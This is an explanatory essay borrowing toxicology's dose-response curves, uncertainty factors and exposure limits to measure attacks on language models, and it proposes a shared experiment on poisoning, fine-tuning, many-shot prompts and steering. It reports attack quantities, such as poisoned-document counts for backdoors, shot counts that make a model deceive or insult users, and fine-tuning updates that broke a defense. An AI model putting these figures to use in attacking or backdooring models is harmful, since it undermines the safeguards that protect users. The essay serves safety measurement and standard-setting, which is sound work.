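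In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the NRC was abandoning ALARA while accepting the model behind it. If risk is proportional to dose, as that model assumes, reducing doses below the limit still prevents some deaths. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer, told Pappas that public exposures were well below 25 mrem but might not stay there without pressure from regulators. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the US Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA by July 2026.

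### A tenth of the dose

The table shows how much the choice of curve matters at low doses. All four curves describe a hypothetical fine-tuning attack with a baseline of 0 and an EC50 of 100 examples. The probit curve is the closest match to the logistic curve with a Hill coefficient of 2, and the two never differ by more than one percentage point.

| Examples | Logistic, h = 2 | Logistic, h = 4 | Probit | Straight line |
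|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 20% | 5.9% | 20.8% | 25% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.34% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.000001% | 0.000003% | 0.5% |

At a tenth of the EC50, the predictions of the two logistic curves differ by a factor of about 100, and an experimenter could tell the curves apart with about a hundred attempts at 50 examples. Telling the first logistic curve from the probit curve would take tens of thousands of attempts in the middle of the range, but at one example their predictions differ about 3,000-fold. In a million attempts at one example, the first logistic curve predicts 100 successes, while the probit curve predicts that there will most likely be none.

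An uncertainty factor avoids extending the curve, but the protection it gives still depends on the curve's shape. On the logistic curve with h = 2, dividing the benchmark dose for a 10 percent response by ten reduces the risk 90-fold. With h = 4, it reduces the risk 9,000-fold. The straight line gives only a tenfold reduction.

When the baseline is above zero, the curve may have no threshold. In the invented steering case from earlier, the log-odds start at −6, a probability of 0.247 percent, and each unit of strength adds 2. A strength of 0.05 raises the probability to 0.273 percent and a strength of 0.1 raises it to 0.302 percent, so doubling the dose roughly doubles the increase. This curve is almost a straight line near zero. The logistic curves in the table are much flatter there because they use the logarithm of the dose.

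### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by measuring small probabilities directly. A model that refuses a request once may still have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of complying. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each request in a small test and use the highest values to predict the highest chance in a much larger set. They extrapolate to more requests rather than to higher doses, but a developer could apply the method to a model at any fixed dose.

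If Q(n) is the chance of compliance that only one request in n exceeds, their method assumes that its negative logarithm falls as a power law:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−β)

They fit the two constants to the ten highest chances in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In an invented example, Q is 0.01 percent for 100 requests and 0.1 percent for 1,000, so its negative logarithm falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, the forecast is 0.6 percent for 10,000 requests and 2 percent for 100,000.

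Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. They mostly measured the probability that a Claude model would give one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the test sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

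Underestimates are the more dangerous errors for a safety limit. The method underestimated the worst request in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the data rather than focusing on the extremes. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

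They also found that the overall risk can be high even if no single request is likely to get a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86 percent.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, but a widely used model may receive billions. They also depend on later requests resembling those in the test. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt to the model, but they didn't test this. Biroli's forecasts from 100 attempts to 10,000 have the same limitation because the later attempts were more random variations of the same kind.

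### What a developer could limit

A cap on the dose makes sense only if someone other than the attacker can enforce it. Developers can filter their training text, restrict what goes into a prompt and screen the examples that customers send to a fine-tuning service. Once they publish a model's parameters, the attacker decides how much to fine-tune or steer it. A standard for such models would have to set a minimum dose that they must withstand.

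For training text, a developer might start from 100 poisoned documents and divide by an uncertainty factor of 10, which would let no more than 10 through. If attackers could plausibly place 10,000 documents, the filter would have to catch 99.9 percent of them. Adding clean text would not relax this target, because backdoors depend on the number of poisoned documents. To limit general damage to the model, the developer would need a second target, set as a share of the training text.

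A cap on shots would be less practical. In Anil and colleagues' figures for Claude 2.0, the success rate for deception reaches 10 percent at roughly 22 shots. An uncertainty factor of 10 would lower the cap to two, and many legitimate prompts contain more examples than that. If insults counted as harm, even 22 shots would be far too many, because the model needed far fewer to start insulting users. Toxicologists face the same choice between endpoints, and the simplest procedure EFSA describes is to use the one with the lowest BMDL. A graded scheme like the NRC's, with more thorough screening as the number of examples grows, might suit prompts better than a single cap.

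Developers' safety frameworks have mostly defined their thresholds by what a model can do, such as whether it could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. A limit on shots or a required number of fine-tuning updates would instead define how much pressure the safeguards have to withstand.

### When someone chooses the dose

Toxicologists normally deal with exposures that nobody designed to do harm. Their uncertainty factors allow for natural variation between species and between people, but an attacker can search for the extremes of that variation.

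Suppose about two thirds of the versions of an attack have an EC50 within a factor of 3 of the median, and the variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A limit set at a tenth of the median EC50 would then be below the EC50 of 98 percent of versions. That would protect well against a version picked at random, but an attacker who tries 100 versions has an 84 percent chance of finding at least one whose EC50 is below the limit. Real attacks can vary a great deal, as Hu and colleagues found when they changed only the style of their poisoned documents.

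Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A 10 percent response is a common benchmark in toxicology, but someone with a 10 percent chance of success on each independent attempt needs only 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the total risk below 10 percent over 10,000 attempts, each attempt must have a chance of about 1 in 100,000. For the invented fine-tuning attack, this puts the limit at 5.7 examples if the Hill coefficient is 4. If the coefficient is 2, the limit falls to a third of an example, which is too low to be usable.

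Attackers can also combine methods while keeping each one below its own limit. If two methods are additive in Loewe's sense, half the limiting dose of each, applied together, has the same effect as the full limiting dose of one. Toxicologists can handle mixtures by converting each ingredient into an equivalent dose of one reference substance. COT describes this approach for substances that act in the same way, but shots, steering and fine-tuning may act differently from one another.

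Attacks also improve after a limit has been set. The TAR developers tested their defense against 500 updates. An uncertainty factor of 10 would have lowered the limit to 50, but the defense held up poorly against another group's attacks, which used at most a third as many. No standard factor can cover future improvements, because their size is unknown.

These objections rule out a limit that promises safety against everyone. They don't rule out one that states what an attack costs a specified attacker. For some carcinogens, EFSA reports a margin of exposure instead of a safe intake. This is the ratio of a reference dose, such as the BMDL for a 10 percent response, to the dose people actually receive. The equivalent for a published model would be

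margin = dose the model withstands ÷ dose the attacker can afford

With the equipment O'Brien and colleagues used, an attacker could run about 99,000 updates in a week. Their filtered models were shown to withstand 10,000, about a tenth as many, though they may be able to withstand more. A useful standard would specify the training data and settings as well as the number of updates.

Regulators revise their limits as evidence accumulates. The NRC and its predecessor have said since 1957 that radiation standards may change with new knowledge, and EFSA has updated its benchmark dose guidance twice since 2009. A company that runs its own model can likewise respond to a stronger attack by lowering a cap on shots or retraining the model. For a model with published parameters, a revised standard can protect only later releases, because people who have downloaded the old version can keep using it.

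## What would one shared experiment have to specify?

A shared experiment would apply poisoning, fine-tuning, shots and steering to one model and measure one behavior. The design below is only an illustration. Its doses are guesses based on earlier results, and a pilot study would probably change many of them.

### One model and one endpoint

To test poisoning, researchers must be able to continue a model's pretraining. Souly and colleagues could do this with Pythia because its developers had published the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the state of the training program. A shared experiment could use a similarly open model with about a billion parameters. Researchers would continue pretraining copies of it for a billion tokens each, some with poisoned documents and some without, and then train every copy in the same way to act as an assistant. The clean copies would be the starting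 models for fine-tuning, shots and steering, so all four arms would share a baseline.

The endpoint is a set of 200 yes-or-no statements about a personality trait, such as narcissism. For each statement, the experimenters record the log-odds of the answer that shows the trait versus the other answer, as Tan, Chanin and colleagues did for steering. This measure needs no judge and detects shifts too small to change the answer. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) used the same kind of measure to test which of two imaginary places a steered model preferred. "Yes" should show the trait for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so that a model that merely agrees more often doesn't seem to have changed its personality.

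A poisoned model may show the trait only when a prompt contains the trigger phrase, so every test prompt in all four arms includes the same one. Repeating the test without the phrase shows whether the poison also affects behavior in general. The poisoned documents, fine-tuning examples, shots and steering vector all draw on one pool of statements, and the 200 test statements come from outside it.

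### Doses and controls

| Arm | Doses | Zero dose | Matched control | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 31, 62, 125, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 documents | Same training on clean text | Equally many clean documents that contain the trigger | Training run |
| Fine-tuning | 12, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 examples out of 1,000 | Starting model | 1,000 harmless examples | Fine-tuning run |
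| Shots | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 | Test statement alone | Equally many harmless shots of the same length | Choice and order of shots |
| Steering | 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.14, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40 of typical activation size | No vector | Random vectors of equal size | Set of examples behind the vector |

The matched controls show how much of a response would occur with any intervention of that kind and size. For fine-tuning, the harmless examples should come from the same source as the ones that show the trait. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a model on ordinary instruction data and found that its willingness to fulfill unsafe requests rose much less when the model itself had written the answers. A control made of the model's own answers would therefore be too mild. Keeping the total at 1,000 examples gives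 every dose the same number of updates, although the number and share of trait examples then rise together.

Harmless shots have to be as long as the others. Kim and colleagues found that long harmless text can weaken some models' refusals as much as harmful examples do.

A random vector usually disturbs a model less than a meaningful vector of the same size, so matching the two by their effect on the output would be a better control for steering. Ferrara's match was within about 1 percent in one model but overshot by 40 percent in another, so experimenters should report how close their match was. They could also add vectors for unrelated contrasts, as Berg and Kaiser did with three (indoor or outdoor, large or small, fast or slow) built in much the same way as their main vector. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, also recommends reversing the intervention to check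 that the response moves back.

### Choosing the doses

Each dose in the table is about twice the one before, or 1.4 times for steering, where a doubling could skip from a weak effect to incoherent text. Equal ratios make sense because going from 31 to 62 documents may matter as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Seven evenly spaced doses up to 2,000 documents would start at 286, so the experiment would miss most of the rise if the curve's midpoint were 100.

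Toxicologists usually begin with a range-finding test. *EthoCRED*, a set of reporting criteria for studies of how pollutants affect animal behavior, gives 3.2 as the typical ratio between neighboring doses and 10 as the upper limit. A guideline for cell toxicity, discussed in *Optimal experimental designs for dose–response studies with continuous endpoints*, uses eight doses centered on the range-finding estimate, each 1.47 times the one below it. The untreated control gets twice as many measurements as any one dose.

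The right ratio between successive doses depends on how steep the curve is. Eight doses, each 1.47 times the one before, cover a 15-fold range. A logistic curve with a Hill coefficient of 1 rises only from 21 to 79 percent over that range, so both ends of the curve remain uncertain. With a coefficient of 4, it rises from 0.5 to 99.5 percent.

The doses also have to lie on both sides of the midpoint. Suppose two fine-tuning curves both have a baseline of zero and a Hill coefficient of 2, but one has a ceiling of 50 percent and an EC50 of 100 examples, and the other has a ceiling of 100 percent and an EC50 of 141. At 20 examples, their responses are 1.9 and 2.0 percent, too close for any practical experiment to tell apart. At 400 examples, they are 47 and 89 percent. Low doses alone therefore can't distinguish a low ceiling from a high EC50. An experiment with only high doses would show the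 ceiling but miss where the curve rose.

Pinto fitted a curve only if he had at least five doses that spanned a fourfold range and lay on both sides of the midpoint. When he applied this rule to 25 pairs of dose series from his earlier study of chat and agents, only one pair met it.

For steering, the experimenters also need a highest usable dose. Berg and Kaiser chose theirs with two tests. In the coherence test, no more than 25 percent of the generated passages could be very short, repetitive or poor in vocabulary. In the arrival test, they fed the steered text back into the unsteered model and checked whether its activations had shifted significantly in the intended direction. The strongest dose that passed both tests was 15 percent of typical activation size in Gemma-3-27B and 70 percent in Mistral-Small-24B, so the range in the table may suit one model and not another. Experimenters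 should not use the arrival test to exclude low doses, because that would remove the part of the curve where the response begins.

### Statements, samples and runs

If each statement counts as a yes or a no and half of the answers show the trait, the standard error with 200 independent statements is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95 percent interval then extends about 7 points either way, and it takes 800 statements to halve it. Averaging the answer probabilities instead of counting answers usually gives a smaller error.

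This error applies when generalizing from the 200 statements to others of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of questions they represent. Experimenters can calculate the answer probabilities exactly for the 200 statements themselves.

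Giving every model the same statements makes the estimated differences between doses more precise. If the answers at two doses have a correlation of 0.8, using the same set of statements instead of separate sets would reduce the standard error of a difference from 5 points to 2.2. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore recommends comparing conditions item by item and publishing intervals for the differences.

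More statements can't reveal how much training runs differ, however. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, five fine-tuning runs with the same data and settings fulfilled between 73 and 82 percent of unsafe requests, depending on the random seed. If all runs answer the same statements, then approximately

total error² = statement error² + (standard deviation between runs)² / number of runs

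Suppose runs at the same dose have a standard deviation of 10 points. One run with 200 statements gives a total error of 10.6 points, and raising the number of statements to 20,000 reduces it only to 10.0. Five runs with 200 statements each reduce it to 5.7. Small effects can require many more runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that a fine-tuning experiment needs about 11 runs per condition to detect an effect of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points.

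Treating all answers as independent would hide this problem. Suppose the experimenters ask each of the 200 statements in 20 wordings and pool the 4,000 answers. The standard error would appear to be 0.8 points, but answers to the same statement tend to resemble one another. If ρ is the correlation between such answers and n is their number per statement, the variance is larger by a factor called the design effect:

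design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

With ρ = 0.5 and n = 20, this is 10.5, so the true standard error is 3.2 times the apparent one, or 2.6 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, cites a finding from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that correctly calculated standard errors can be more than three times those usually published. Corrections for grouped data also work poorly with few groups. *GYROval* (2026) reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to have a 5 percent false alarm rate have a rate of 8 to 12 percent, and the rate would presumably be higher with five training runs.

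A hierarchical model keeps the levels apart. It gives statement i in training run j its own EC50:

log EC50(i, j) = m + a(i) + c(j)

Here m is the typical value, a(i) is how far statement i departs from it, and c(j) is how far run j departs from it. For shots, j is a choice and order of examples, and for steering, it is the set of examples used to build the vector. The statistical model estimates m and the spread of a and c. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe models of this type for AI evaluations and warn that analyses that omit these levels of variation tend to overestimate effects.

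The hierarchical model is especially useful when compute limits the number of runs. With five runs at a single dose, the true standard deviation between runs could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. If runs vary equally at all seven doses, the model can use all 35 runs to estimate it, which narrows the range to 0.8 to 1.4 times.

### What to report

For each arm, the experimenters would publish the response at every dose and in every run, and the fitted EC50, slope and ceiling, all with intervals. They would also report the share of coherent text and a score on a general ability test at each dose, and the error rates of any judge that assessed the text. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that also covers how researchers chose the number of runs, what size of effect they could detect, and which analyses they planned in advance.

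Biologists have rules for when a fitted midpoint is worth publishing. *Comparative evaluation of green-synthesized CeO2-rich and multi-rare-earth-containing oxide-rich nanoparticles* gives a midpoint only if the response reached 50 percent within the tested range, and otherwise reports "not reached". That study used three doses and fixed the ceiling at 100 percent. The shared experiment couldn't fix the ceiling, because it has to measure it. *Comparison of baricitinib, upadacitinib, and tofacitinib mediated regulation of cytokine signaling*, a study of three immune drugs, rejected a midpoint if its standard error amounted to a factor of eight or more. Such rules prevent meaningless midpoints from being reported, but readers also need to know how many curves failed, because an intervention that works erratically could otherwise look reliable.

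If a steering curve crosses its midpoint again as the output collapses, the experimenters could report the lowest dose at which it crosses, as *Standardized high-throughput evaluation of cell-based compound screens* recommends, as long as they show the whole curve beside the number.

A shared experiment would have to fix its rule for excluding incoherent text in advance. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) shows that its steering effects kept their direction in highly coherent responses, but the researchers chose the coherence threshold after seeing the results. Unusable answers cause a similar problem. At Fan's highest steering strength, only 72 percent of the answers in the gratitude experiment were in a usable format. If 90 percent of the usable answers showed a trait, the share among all answers could be from 65 to 93 percent.

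The report should also include doses that had no effect, with evidence that the intervention took place. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) recommends stating how often steering changed an answer, so that readers don't mistake a vector that did nothing for evidence that the model resists steering.

### Cost, stale tests and missed attacks

Pretraining takes the most compute. The experiment needs 55 runs, with five at each of seven doses, ten clean runs, and five control runs at each of two doses. If each run continues from a checkpoint for a billion tokens, they would process 55 billion tokens in total, about half of what *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports for training a single 1-billion-parameter model from scratch. Continuing from a checkpoint is practical, but it can't show whether poison from early in pretraining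 would fade. A few full pretraining runs at one or two doses would partly test that.

The results might also apply only to the model tested. Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to models pretrained on 25 data mixtures, with three pretraining runs per mixture, and measured how often each jailbreak prompt got past each model's refusals. Across prompts, these rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data also differed. Repeating the arms that need less compute on several pretraining runs would show how much the curves vary. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs at each of five model sizes.

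A standard set of statements may become less useful once it is public, because developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. Chang and colleagues had to remove some benchmark prompts because they also appeared in the models' safety training data. The organizers could keep some statements private and replace them regularly, testing a few models on both the old and new sets so that scores can be compared. Replacing statements would not help if developers suppressed the trait in questionnaires but left harmful behavior unchanged, so the experiment should also include a more realistic endpoint at a few doses.

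A fixed protocol may also miss the worst attack. Chang and colleagues found that the best of 91 attack templates for one model was also the best for a model from another pretraining run on the same data in only 27 percent of comparisons. A standard attack could be close to the worst case for one model and weak against another, making the second look more robust than it is. Researchers should therefore run an open search for stronger attacks alongside the protocol and report its results separately, because the amount of searching would differ between models.

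### Which comparisons would be valid

The protocol would allow fair comparisons of one intervention across versions of the same model, such as with and without a defense. If the curves had the same shape, relative potency would describe the difference. It would also be reasonable to compare different models on poisoned documents, fine-tuning examples and shots if the training settings and materials were the same. Steering strengths would still be only roughly comparable between models, even if expressed as fractions of activation size.

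Within one model, the experimenters could compare the ceilings of all four interventions, because each ceiling is a probability of the same answers. They could also identify doses with equal effects, such as 16 shots and a steering strength of 0.2, but only for that trait and those materials.

An EC50 of 250 documents and an EC50 of 16 shots would still be in different units, so comparing them wouldn't show which intervention is more potent. The curves for a personality trait also wouldn't predict how many documents or shots it takes to make a model help with a crime.
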